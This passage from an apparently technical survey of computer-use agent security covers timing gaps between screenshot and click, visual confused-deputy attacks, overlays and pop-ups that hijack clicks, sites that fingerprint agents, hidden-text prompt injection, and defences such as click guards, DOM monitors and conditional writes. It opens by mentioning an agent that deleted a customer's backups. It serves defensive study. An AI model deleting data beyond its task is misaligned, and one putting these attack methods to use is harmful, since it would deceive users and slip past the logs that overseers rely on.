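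The call also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Crane reported them deleted. Railway later recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse deletions through the API for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. An agent can still name the wrong volume, but someone now has time to notice and undo the deletion.

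### The visual confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file in that folder, named it as the destination, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

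The compiler took the file's name from the user and the permission to write from its own account. Capability systems, a family of security designs, prevent this by requiring whoever names an object to also supply the permission to use it. A token limited to the staging environment follows a similar principle.

Liu and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to agents that read the screen. In the notation used here, a *visual confused deputy* event occurs when a model chooses a click $a$ from a screenshot and

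$$\mathsf{Bind}(a, s) = e_{\text{actual}} \neq e_{\text{perceived}},$$

where $e_{\text{perceived}}$ is the element the model meant to click and $e_{\text{actual}}$ is the element at those coordinates on the real display. They name three causes:

- **Grounding errors:** the model misjudges where the element is.
- **Altered screenshots:** a compromised program changes the picture before the model receives it.
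- **Changes in between:** the screen changes after the screenshot and before the click, a TOCTOU fault.

This definition covers more than Hardy's case. It includes a click that misses "Place order" and hits a harmless link beside it, even though nobody has misused any permission. Altered screenshots are the closest match to Hardy's compiler. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, a program between the display and the model swaps the pictures of two buttons on a security dashboard, so the model would see "Acknowledge Alert" where the real screen has a button that resets administrator credentials. The demonstration used a script instead of a model. The script clicked where a model would have clicked, and the dialog for resetting credentials opened.

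An attacker who controls that program could press the reset button themselves, because the program also carries out the agent's clicks. The swap mainly helps to hide the attack. The log would contain a screenshot, a click that matches it, and the model's statement that it was acknowledging an alert. Liu and colleagues point out that only a screenshot saved directly from the display would reveal the swap. They also argue that the attack would pass for one of the agent's ordinary misclicks, but this argument relies on the mistaken figure of 56.7%.

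### A guard with two checks

As a defence, Liu and colleagues propose a separate program that examines each click before the executor carries it out. An image check cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls. A text check compares the model's written reasoning with stored descriptions of permitted and dangerous actions. The program blocks the click if either check finds a closer match among the restricted controls or dangerous actions than among the permitted ones. The process takes about 14 milliseconds.

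They tested the guard on 260 screenshots from *ScreenSpot-Pro*, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, for an F1 score of 0.915. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked clicks that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong clicks that the guard blocked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

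The image check alone scored 0.889.

Three quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, which makes the guard look better than it would with a more accurate model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 clicks and 927 are correct, in line with GPT-6 Astra's score on the same benchmark. If the guard's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would block about 64 of the 73 wrong clicks and about 104 of the correct ones. Most of the clicks it blocked would be correct, and its F1 score would fall to about 0.53. Real misclicks may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones, particularly when they land on a similar control next to the intended one.

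Another test used 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", which look the same whether or not the click is harmful. The image check scored 0 and the text check scored 1.0. The reasoning in the harmful cases openly described actions such as sending stolen API keys, which gave the text check clear evidence. On the *ScreenSpot-Pro* screenshots, however, the text check misjudged 24.2% of the correct clicks.

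An agent that means to filter invoices but presses "Apply" in the Orders table would probably pass both checks, because the picture shows an ordinary button and the agent's reasoning describes a permitted action.

Some of the guard's successes also have little to do with wrong targets. In 13 scenarios based on the safety benchmark OS-Harm, it blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven was a mismatch between intention and target, a click on "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guard blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

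The guard checks one click at a time, so it misses harmful text typed into an email and series of harmless-looking clicks that together do damage. It also needs examples from the setting where it will be used. When Liu and colleagues classified OS-Harm's instructions with examples from a different benchmark, the text method flagged every harmless instruction as dangerous. The guard has to capture the display itself to protect against altered screenshots, because otherwise its image check would examine the same altered screenshot the model received.

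On a web page, a program can often find the target without comparing pictures, as in OpenAI's parcel exercise. Looking up the permitted control on the live page tests $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$ directly. This lookup could distinguish three identical "Apply" buttons if someone has specified which table the agent may change. The program cannot do this lookup in a remote-desktop window that it receives only as an image.

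## When the state changes before the action lands

While an agent is deciding whether to order the two lamps, the shop raises their price from 24 to 28 dollars each. The total was 53 dollars when the agent observed the page, but by the time it presses "Place order", the total is 61, which is over the user's limit of 60. The order is wrong even though the agent read the page correctly and pressed the right button.

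The observation-to-action gap is the time between capturing an observation and carrying out the action based on it. Suppose the executor captures the observation at time $t_c$, when the state is $s_c$, and applies action $a$ at time $t_u$, when the state is $s_u$. Jiang and colleagues say that a fault occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

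A change of state does harm when it makes the same action refer to something else, for example when a cookie notice appears where the agent is about to click. Other changes, such as a clock on the page advancing by a second, do no harm.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name, but between the two steps an attacker makes the name point to a different file. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in agents as a "perception–execution mismatch". The mismatch is one of the three causes of a visual confused deputy event. There is still little research on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers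 on the subject.

### The same button at a different price

The price rise doesn't move or replace the "Place order" button, so the click still reaches its target. Jiang and colleagues cover this case by letting $\mathsf{Bind}$ return a value as well as an element. The click then means "order at 53 dollars" when the agent looks and "order at 61 dollars" when the agent acts.

This reading is a little too strict. If the total had risen to 55, the value would have changed, but the user would still want the lamps. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a study of agents that change records through tools, instead write down the conditions that make an action acceptable. Let $P(a, s)$ be true if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. A change in the gap matters if

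$$P(a, s_c) \text{ is true} \quad \text{and} \quad P(a, s_u) \text{ is false}.$$

For the lamps, $P$ includes the condition "the total is below 60", which is true at 53 and 55 and false at 61. The same form covers a login code that expires while the agent is typing it. However, someone has to state the conditions to use this form, whereas a program can detect that a value has changed without any information about why it matters.

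### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and measured the time from capturing a screenshot to sending the mouse or keyboard input. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 and a range of 3.18 to 13.23.

Ten tasks with one model can't establish a general average, but other figures are similar. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives 3 to 5 seconds as the usual interval between an agent's screenshots. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the browser agent they used to test a defence spends 10 to 15 seconds planning, and Xu quotes a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for Android agents. All of these intervals are long enough for a computer to open a new window, which can take only a few hundredths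 of a second.

Many tests hide the effect of the gap because nothing on the test page changes while the agent thinks. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran the same tasks with the interface paused and with it running. In one task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, but an agent using Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.3 seconds to click it. The agent succeeded in every paused trial and failed in every live one.

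A faster agent would have caught the notification, but speed doesn't solve every case. In another task, the agent had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. Its click arrived before the deadline but missed every time, because the agent aimed at the balloon's position in the original screenshot.

### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built the DynWeb benchmark to find out which agents are vulnerable. It has nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. They tested ten open-source agents on all fourteen cases.

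| What changes | Constructed pages | Real sites | Three agents that act on elements | Seven agents that click coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | a pop-up covers a link; a carousel rotates; a late advertisement takes an item's place | carousels on eBay and Amazon | no failures in 5 cases | failed all 5 |
| Data | a ticket price or an auction bid passes the user's limit; a share price stops rising; an item sells out | Apple's share price, Bitcoin's price, a shared Google Sheet | failed all 7 | failed all 7 |
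| Expiry | a one-time password or a CAPTCHA runs out | none | failed both | failed both |

Three agents withstood the layout changes, namely Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use. When a carousel rotates, a reference to advertisement A still points to A, but A's old coordinates point to whatever has replaced it. If A has gone, the reference usually produces an error.

Midscene receives structured information about the page but acts by clicking at coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases, as the purely screenshot-driven agents did. Reading the page's structure is therefore not enough to protect an agent. It affects what the agent knows at $t_c$, but the way the agent names its target determines what the executor looks for on the live page at $t_u$.

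Naming the element didn't help when a price changed or a code expired. The target was still there, and even a detailed observation couldn't include changes that happened after it was made.

The scheduled changes were timed to fall inside the gap, so the study shows that these agents can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary use. Some of the real cases also set a very strict standard. Bitcoin's price on the site CoinMarketCap updates every few seconds, and an agent failed if the price it reported was no longer the one on the page. A person reading the price aloud could fail that test too. The consequences of a failure also differ widely. An expired password usually means trying again, but a ticket bought for $700 when the limit was $600 may be hard to return.

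### Watching the page while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page during the gap. For the lamp order it would work like this:

1. When the executor captures its observation, it attaches two monitors that browsers provide. `MutationObserver` logs elements that appear or disappear, text that changes, and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. `ResizeObserver` logs changes in the size of visible elements.
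2. Both monitors keep logging while the model plans.
3. Just before the click, the executor reads the logs. If they are empty, it clicks. If they contain anything, it drops the click and tells the user that the page has changed.

The researchers added this defence to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed all fourteen cases, and ran each case ten times. Without the defence, the fault occurred at least once in every case. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because it still chose its action from an old observation. With the monitors, the fault did not occur in any run, and each turn took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

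A ratio of 0% means that the agent did not carry out the outdated action, but it may not have finished the task either. For example, when a login code has expired, the monitor can stop the agent from submitting it, but the user is still not logged in. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the protected agent completed.

The executor reads the logs and clicks in two separate steps, which leaves about 0.13 seconds exposed. An attacker could try to change the page in exactly that interval. If planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$ seconds, and the exposed interval lasts $w$ seconds, the best chance with one scheduled change is

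$$\frac{w}{b - a} = \frac{0.13}{15 - 10} = 2.6\%.$$

In practice, attacks did worse. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, attacks succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a change at a fixed time and three of 1,000 with a change at a random time. Changing the page repeatedly would not improve the odds much, because any change before the final check stops the click. But it could easily keep the agent from ever finishing.

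The monitors cover the page and any embedded frames from the same site, but not a payment form that another company supplies in its own frame. More importantly for the lamp order, they can't detect a change that never reaches the page. If the shop raises the price on its server but the open page still displays 53, both logs stay empty and the executor places the order.

### Comparing screenshots before the click

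Monitors inside a web page also miss a window that another program opens on top of the browser. Xu's defence is meant for whole desktops and compares the screen before and after the gap:

1. Just before the click, the program takes a new screenshot.
2. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click with the same square in the original screenshot. The comparison uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The program cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
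3. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
4. It lists the open windows and cancels the click if a new one has a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

Xu tested the defence against attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. In 135 trials, a program opened a banner, a dialog or a full-screen window one second after the agent's screenshot. In the other 45, the program had prepared a hidden window and raised it over a "Place Order" button. The defence stopped the click in all 180 trials and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay.

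Without the defence, the raised window had caught all of Claude's clicks. It caught 57.8% of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because Xu had positioned it where Claude tends to click and the other models clicked slightly lower. An attacker who knew which model was running could move the window to where that model tends to click.

Another attack used a transparent layer that covered the whole web page. The layer was inactive when the agent took its screenshot and became active one second later, without changing any pixels. When the agent clicked, the layer sent the order form to the attacker's address. The screenshot defence let 44 of 45 of these clicks through, and it stopped the other one only because of an unrelated animation in the browser.

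Like the lamp page before and after the shop saved the order, the two states look identical:

$$f_{\text{render}}(s_c) = f_{\text{render}}(s_u) \quad \text{while} \quad \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathsf{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

A stricter threshold would therefore only have produced more false alarms. A program could find the layer by querying the browser for the top element at the click's coordinates. Xu suggests adding a DOM check but did not test one.

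Jiang and colleagues' monitors might not catch the layer either. A new element in the page would appear in their log, but Xu's layer began as a hidden element that a change of style made active, and `style` is not among the attributes that Jiang and colleagues name. Nobody has tested the monitors against this layer, and the result might depend on whether the size monitor picks it up when it becomes active.

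Xu assumes that the attacker can already run programs in the user's desktop session, and someone with that access has simpler ways to do harm. A script on a web page doesn't need that access to add a transparent layer to the page, so this attack is more realistic than the raised window.

### Pages that never stand still

Both defences treat change as a sign of danger, but many web pages change constantly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements that refresh and other changing content can trigger their monitors and cause needless interruptions. They don't measure how often this happens.

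Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Xu had also set the thresholds on a quiet Ubuntu desktop. The 0.2% threshold is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, or a square 64 pixels wide, and a single animated advertisement can easily exceed it. Raising the threshold would prevent that false alarm, but Xu's corner banner changed only 1.1% of the screen, so a much higher threshold would miss the banner too.

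Li and Shi also found that loading spinners and blinking cursors disrupt simple comparisons between frames. One way around this is to compare a short description of the page instead of its pixels. *WebFovea* (2026) presents an agent for live websites that checks whether each action had any effect by comparing the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and keyboard focus before and after the action. Ticking clocks and rotating carousels don't disrupt this comparison.

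But a coarse description can miss the change that matters. The original version of *WebFovea* missed changes inside embedded frames and the replacement of one tooltip with another of the same length. A record of this kind would also show the lamp page as unchanged, because "53" and "61" have the same length.

For a known task, a program can make fewer but better checks. Before pressing "Place order", it could reread the total and the quantity and ignore the advertisements. This requires specifying which values matter, which again means specifying the condition $P(a, s)$.

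### After a change turns up

Stopping and alerting the user is cautious, but an agent that did so on every busy page wouldn't be very useful. Chen and Wang compared three alternatives with Qwen3.8-27B. The program could carry out the original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the decision and refresh only the click position or the text to type. The table gives successful trials out of 100.

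| Task | Keep the action | Run the model again | Refresh the position or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifting at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifting at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon that jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code that changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again works if the page then stays still, but otherwise the new decision is out of date by the time it arrives. On the slow balloon, the extra delay turned a sure hit into a sure miss. A second run of the model added as much as 6.1 seconds, while refreshing a position took about a thousandth of a second.

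Chen and Wang had to specify what the refresh searches for, and they wrote a separate one for each kind of task. The refresh also works only if the agent's decision is still right. In a task where a trading signal reversed, a fresh coordinate didn't help because the agent needed to make a new decision.

In the lamp order, if a banner pushes the "Place order" button down by 50 pixels, the executor can safely update the coordinate. But if the total changes to 61, updating the number and clicking anyway would violate the user's instruction. Either the model has to decide again, or a program has to compare the new total with the limit.

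### Stale reads between tool calls

An agent that uses APIs doesn't have to deal with buttons that move, but the data it has read can still change before it acts. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar, but someone else might take that hour before the agent books it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem with tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Of 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, they labelled 56 as vulnerable because a later call relied on data from an earlier one.

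They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's instructions to discourage plans that check and then act. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because the tasks left little choice of tools.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** A program looked for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
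- **Fusing two tools into one.** With no pause for the model to think between the calls, the gap in the messaging tasks shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. A monitor that catches 14% of those plans would flag about eight, or 12% of the 66 tasks, so the figures may count only the runs that the monitor flagged.

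Fusing had the clearest effect, although 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to write to the same record. Fusing also means the model can't check what was read before the tool acts on it. A fused tool that fetches the lamp total and pays it therefore needs the 60-dollar limit as an input, or it will pay even a total above the limit.

The gap can be much longer than the pause between two calls. An agent's context keeps the result of a read exactly as it was, and the agent may rely on it many steps later. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded an example with two agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run programs together. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. The other had to create a trial copy of one service:

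| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| at the start | The repairing agent lists the services and finds three to fix. |
| 4.5 s | The copying agent reads which version the service is running. It is the faulty one. |
| 6.1 s | The copying agent creates the trial copy with the faulty version. |
| 8.2 s | The repairing agent fixes the three services on its list. |

Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy stayed in place, ready to receive real traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the good version.

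Databases often prevent such mix-ups with locks, which make other programs wait until the current one has finished. A lock that lasts milliseconds in a database can last minutes when an agent holds it. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, running two or more agents at once with locks was only 4% faster than running them one after another. Letting agents work without locks and restarting any that ran into a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. Their own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and leaves the model to judge whether its plan still holds. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, but the inexpensive model they tested misjudged a notice in 5% of trials.

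### Writes with a condition attached

A server can close the gap by checking and changing a record in one step. Suppose the shop gives every order a version number that goes up with each change, and the agent read version 17. The update could then be:

```text
UPDATE orders SET status = 'placed'
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 17
```

If the price has changed in the meantime, the order is now at version 18, so the update matches no record and changes nothing. This is called a conditional write. Web servers support it through the `If-Match` header, Kubernetes through the `resourceVersion` field, and Amazon's DynamoDB database through condition expressions.

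Checking the state and then writing doesn't give the same protection as a conditional write. Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, on a PostgreSQL database while another program changed the data at the worst moment. Unconditional writes had unsafe results in 45.5% of trials. A separate check followed by a write did no better, because the data changed after the check. Conditional writes had no unsafe results for the conditions the researchers specified.

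A version number changes for harmless reasons too, for instance when someone adds a note to the order. The alternative is to put the user's condition into the write:

```text
UPDATE orders SET status = 'placed'
WHERE id = 1042 AND total < 60
```

In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the writes and the check of the actual conditions blocked none. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes themselves, so these percentages can be used to compare the two methods but not to predict how often either would block an agent in real use.

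When the model wrote the version number into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the program around the model stored the number itself. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. If it reads 17 but gives 18, and a harmful change moves the record to 18, the server accepts the write.

Conditions that check only one record can miss changes elsewhere in the database. In another test, a new job began to depend on a file just before the agent deleted it. The database stored that dependency in a different table, so neither the version check nor the condition check detected it. Adding the other table to the condition helped if the dependency was already saved, but not if the two operations overlapped. When they overlapped, both programs had to lock the same record first.

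A version check would not have prevented the faulty trial copy either. The copying agent created the copy at 6.1 seconds, two seconds before the repair, so the version it had read was still current.

An agent may also retry after its write is blocked. Zheng and colleagues notified models that their write had failed, in situations where every retry was unsafe. Models that were told only that the version had changed retried in 48.2% of cases when given possibly outdated data, and in 26.6% when given current data. The rate fell to 5.2% when they were told that a necessary condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which one. For the lamps, "the total is now 61, and the limit is 60" is therefore a much better reply than "version conflict".

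### The price rise in three kinds of agent

If the shop charges the current price without asking for another confirmation, all three kinds of agent can order the lamps for 61 dollars, but different checks can stop them.

A pixel-based agent clicks at (980, 630), where the button still is. Xu's comparison might not detect the new total even if the page displays it. The threshold of 0.2% is about 2,500 pixels on a 1440 by 900 screen, and two digits in ordinary text cover a few hundred. The comparison would probably detect the change only if the total were within 80 pixels of the click.

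If a DOM-based agent tries to press `e12`, which still refers to the right button, Jiang and colleagues' monitors would log the changed text and stop the action. They could also do this for a pixel-based agent working in a browser, because the executor runs the monitors and the model doesn't need to read the DOM. The monitors wouldn't help either agent if the price had changed only on the server.

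An API-based agent sends the `complete` request after reading a total of 53 dollars in the shop's last reply. If the shop supports conditional requests, the program can attach the version it read or the 60-dollar limit, and the server will refuse the order. If the price had instead fallen to 23 dollars per lamp, the version check would still have blocked the order, but the limit would have allowed it.

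Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze part of a page while the agent checks it and clicks. The other would let the agent send an action with a precondition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would act only if the precondition still held. Either could close the remaining 0.13-second gap, but the shop's server could still change the price while the page showed the old one. Preventing that would require changes by the shop. For example, the page could send the displayed total with the order, and the server could reject the order if the total no longer matched.

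## When the picture and the page structure disagree

Two channels can also differ about a page that isn't changing. Suppose the shop's developer made the "Place order" button by copying an old "Save for later" button. The developer changed the visible text but forgot the accessibility label, a separate name meant for screen readers. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive this:

```text
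- button "Save for later" [ref=e12]
```

A pixel-based agent would see "Place order" in the same spot. Both agents have read their input correctly. What the button does depends on the page's code and the shop's server, not on either text.

### Who sees what

| Mismatch | A person sees | The screenshot shows | The page structure contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text positioned off-screen | nothing | nothing | the text |
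| An accessibility label that differs from the visible text | the visible text | the visible text | the label, and in the DOM also the visible text |
| Text inside an image | the text | the text | a description, if someone wrote one |
| Very faint text | usually nothing | the text, faintly | the text |
| Look-alike characters | a familiar word | a familiar word | unfamiliar character codes |
| A page that the server changes for agents | the ordinary page | the agents' version | the agents' version |

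Off-screen text often has a good purpose, such as the "Skip to main content" link that many sites put there for people who use screen readers. But attackers can also use it for prompt injection, planting instructions where an agent will read them to draw it away from the user's task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a demonstration in which invisible white text in Gmail manipulated Google's Gemini.

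An agent that reads the structure may also find a control before it is visible. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appears only while the mouse pointer is over a panel. Of the six agents they tested, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it, and both read the page's structure.

If the lamp shop's notice about express delivery is an image without a description, a DOM-based agent may find little more than the image's file name. Attackers can also put instructions in images. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such instructions affect only agents that process the image.

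Screenshots can also contain things that people miss. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a study of agents on phones, describes agents receiving screenshots that include very low-contrast text, or content in areas that the phone's display hides from the user.

When characters look alike, the page structure is often the better guide. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different codes, so a program that compares two web addresses can tell them apart when a person can't. The picture and the structure can also differ without any intent to deceive. Some sites use fonts that draw a bin or a heart for a character code with no other meaning, so the structure contains the code and only the picture shows the icon.

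### Accidental mismatches

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of Android screens that people had re-examined. In that set, 10.6% of the entries in the recorded structure had no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry.

Zhang and colleagues also searched 38 live websites and collected 225 elements whose text in the page structure differed from the text on screen. In some, the accessibility label or tooltip used different words. In others, the program had captured the structure just before a clock, counter or price ticker changed, and the screenshot just after, but the model receives the two together as one observation. Because the researchers were looking for disagreements, the 225 examples can't be used to estimate how common they are across the web.

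### Which channel models follow

Many agents receive both a screenshot and a page structure, so Zhang and colleagues tested which one models follow when the two conflict. In one example, the screenshot showed a control labelled "Reservations", but the researchers changed its text in the page structure to "Budget Truck". They then asked the model what the control's label was.

A wrong answer could simply mean that the model can't read the picture. To rule this out, the researchers first showed each model the screenshot alone. Let $C$ be the set of controls that the model read correctly in that test, $b_i$ the altered text for control $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer when it received both channels. Their main measure, the Perception–Fusion Gap, is

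$$\mathrm{PFG} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = b_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A gap of 0.5 means that the model gave the altered text for half of the controls it could read.

Across seven models and 120 web controls, the gap ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Two people given the same screenshots and page structures followed the altered text only 3% of the time. GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, had a gap of 0.51, which fell to 0.05 when the prompt stated that the screenshot was authoritative. The other models were mostly small, so the figures may not hold for models released since.

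On the unedited examples from live websites, four open models followed a differently worded label or tooltip in at most 8% of cases, but an outdated value in 38% to 88%. The result for outdated values comes from only 42 examples on 11 sites. The models likely followed outdated values more often because these look just like current ones. If the structure contains a total of 53 dollars and the screenshot shows 61, nothing about "53" suggests that it is old.

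The study counts the picture as correct by definition, which suits questions about what is on the screen. But the page structure can still help agents when the picture is unclear. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, accuracy fell to 54% and 59% for the two models they tested. Adding a correct structure raised it to 95% and 100%.

### Pages served differently to agents

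A website can send an agent a different page from the one it sends to people. Some differences are harmless, such as a mobile layout for a narrow window or a cookie notice that appears only in certain countries. The same page can also render differently in different environments. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) presents a tool that compares these renderings to look for collapsed layouts and stretched elements.

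A site has to recognise agents before it can deliberately treat them differently. Kang and colleagues designed a site for this purpose and recorded 30 visits each from six agents, people and three traditional crawlers. Using complete visits, their classifier identified every agent and distinguished all of them from people, and mouse and keyboard behaviour was decisive. After only three requests, its average F1 score was just over 0.60. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT could be recognised sooner because every request they sent included a header identifying a browser running without a visible window.

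Kang and colleagues note that some websites already serve misleading content to bots they detect, as a defence against scraping. They suggest that a site could show a harmless page first, then choose what to show next after identifying the visitor. A dishonest shop could use the same method to show agents a higher price.

Comparing the agent's screenshot with the DOM wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because both come from the page that the server sent to the agent. A user who opened the same address later to investigate would probably see the ordinary page. It would be better to compare the agent's page with a copy that an ordinary browser captured at about the same time, though a difference could still come from the visitor's location, language or login.

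### Whether one channel is safer

Shapira and colleagues argue that planted text can affect every kind of agent, and that an agent using both screenshots and the DOM is also open to instructions inside images. In their demonstrations, a planted comment sent OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, to another website. Instructions inside an image made OpenOperator, which reads both, reload a page until it crashed. Because the agents faced different attacks, the demonstrations can't show whether screenshots or the DOM are the safer input.

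Korgul and colleagues made a direct comparison, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

| What the agent received | Runs | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 104 | 9 | 8.7% |
| Accessibility tree and screenshots | 105 | 11 | 10.5% |

The difference is not statistically significant, but screenshots may still have an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from an attack success rate about 6 percentage points lower with screenshots to one about 10 points higher, so screenshots could cut the rate by more than half or more than double it. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.8 points would have taken about 4,000 runs in each group.

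The test also included no pixel-based agent. Both versions could read the planted text in the accessibility tree, and both acted on named elements. The result is evidence about adding screenshots to a tree-reading agent, on one website and with one model. That agent completed the user's task in only 12.5% of runs with the tree alone and 8.6% with screenshots added, so a more capable agent might behave differently.

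Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the same manipulation on both kinds of agent. They left the screenshot and the elements' positions unchanged, but in the page structure they assigned the target's text to a different element. Two models that answered with screen coordinates followed the altered structure in 2% to 7% of cases, while OS-Atlas, which names an element from a list, followed it in 96% to 97%.

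These models had different training, so the researchers also took a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only the form of its answer:

| How the model named its target | Followed the altered structure |
|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | 11% |
| Element ID | 64% |
| Position in a list | 90% |
| Text label | 98% |

Clicking at coordinates protected the model here, but it failed on 43% of the controls even when the channels agreed, more than with any other form of answer. The experiment also favoured coordinates because the researchers altered only the structure. If an attacker had swapped the pictures of two buttons, as in the visual confused deputy demonstration, the structure would have been more reliable.

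An agent that clicks at coordinates can still depend on the page structure. When the researchers added an element that existed only in the structure, Qwen2.5-VL clicked at its coordinates 84% of the time, although the screenshot showed nothing there. An agent that received only screenshots couldn't have known about the element.

Sometimes a tree-reading agent and a screenshot agent both fail at the same obstacle. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a paper on shortening accessibility trees, describes a flight-booking page behind a privacy dialog. The tree-reading agent tried to use the controls behind the dialog, the same mistake Vardanyan describes. The screenshot agent recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps.

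### Finding planted instructions in different views

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect planted instructions, most of them found on real websites. They converted each page into HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and kept only pages where the instructions appeared in all four. This makes the comparison fair but excludes attacks that appear in only one format. About 30% of the pages from real websites dropped out at this stage, although some were dropped because the clean copy of the page failed a check.

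Models given the same instructions for every view still missed different attacks depending on the view. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.7% of the attacks in its best text view, and 87.7% when a warning in any of the three text views counted. Counting any warning also combines the false alarms. The model flagged 35% of harmless pages from accessibility trees alone, so the combined false-alarm rate is at least 35%.

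Switching from text to screenshots lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 score only from 0.83 in its best text view to 0.79, but lowered GPT-5.4 nano's from 0.78 to 0.38. A detector's results with one view are therefore a poor guide to its results with another.

Models also didn't always resist attacks they could detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed planted instructions during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test.

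### Checking one channel against the other

An agent can catch errors by comparing its screenshot with the page structure, or one model's reading with another's. Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy to catch faults. In N-version programming, for example, several teams write separate programs for the same job, and a disagreement between the results signals an error.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) added such checks to an agent that uses two models. A planning model, which never sees the screen, writes the complete plan, including its branches, before the page opens. A separate vision model then answers questions such as "Where is the cookie notice?" Text on the page can't add steps to the plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes and where it clicks. For example, an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice and lead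 the agent to another website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

Their two checks work as follows:

1. The vision model proposes a position to click.
2. In the DOM consistency check, another model compares the position and the original instruction with the page structure. It should object if, for instance, the position lies inside a frame labelled "Advertisement".
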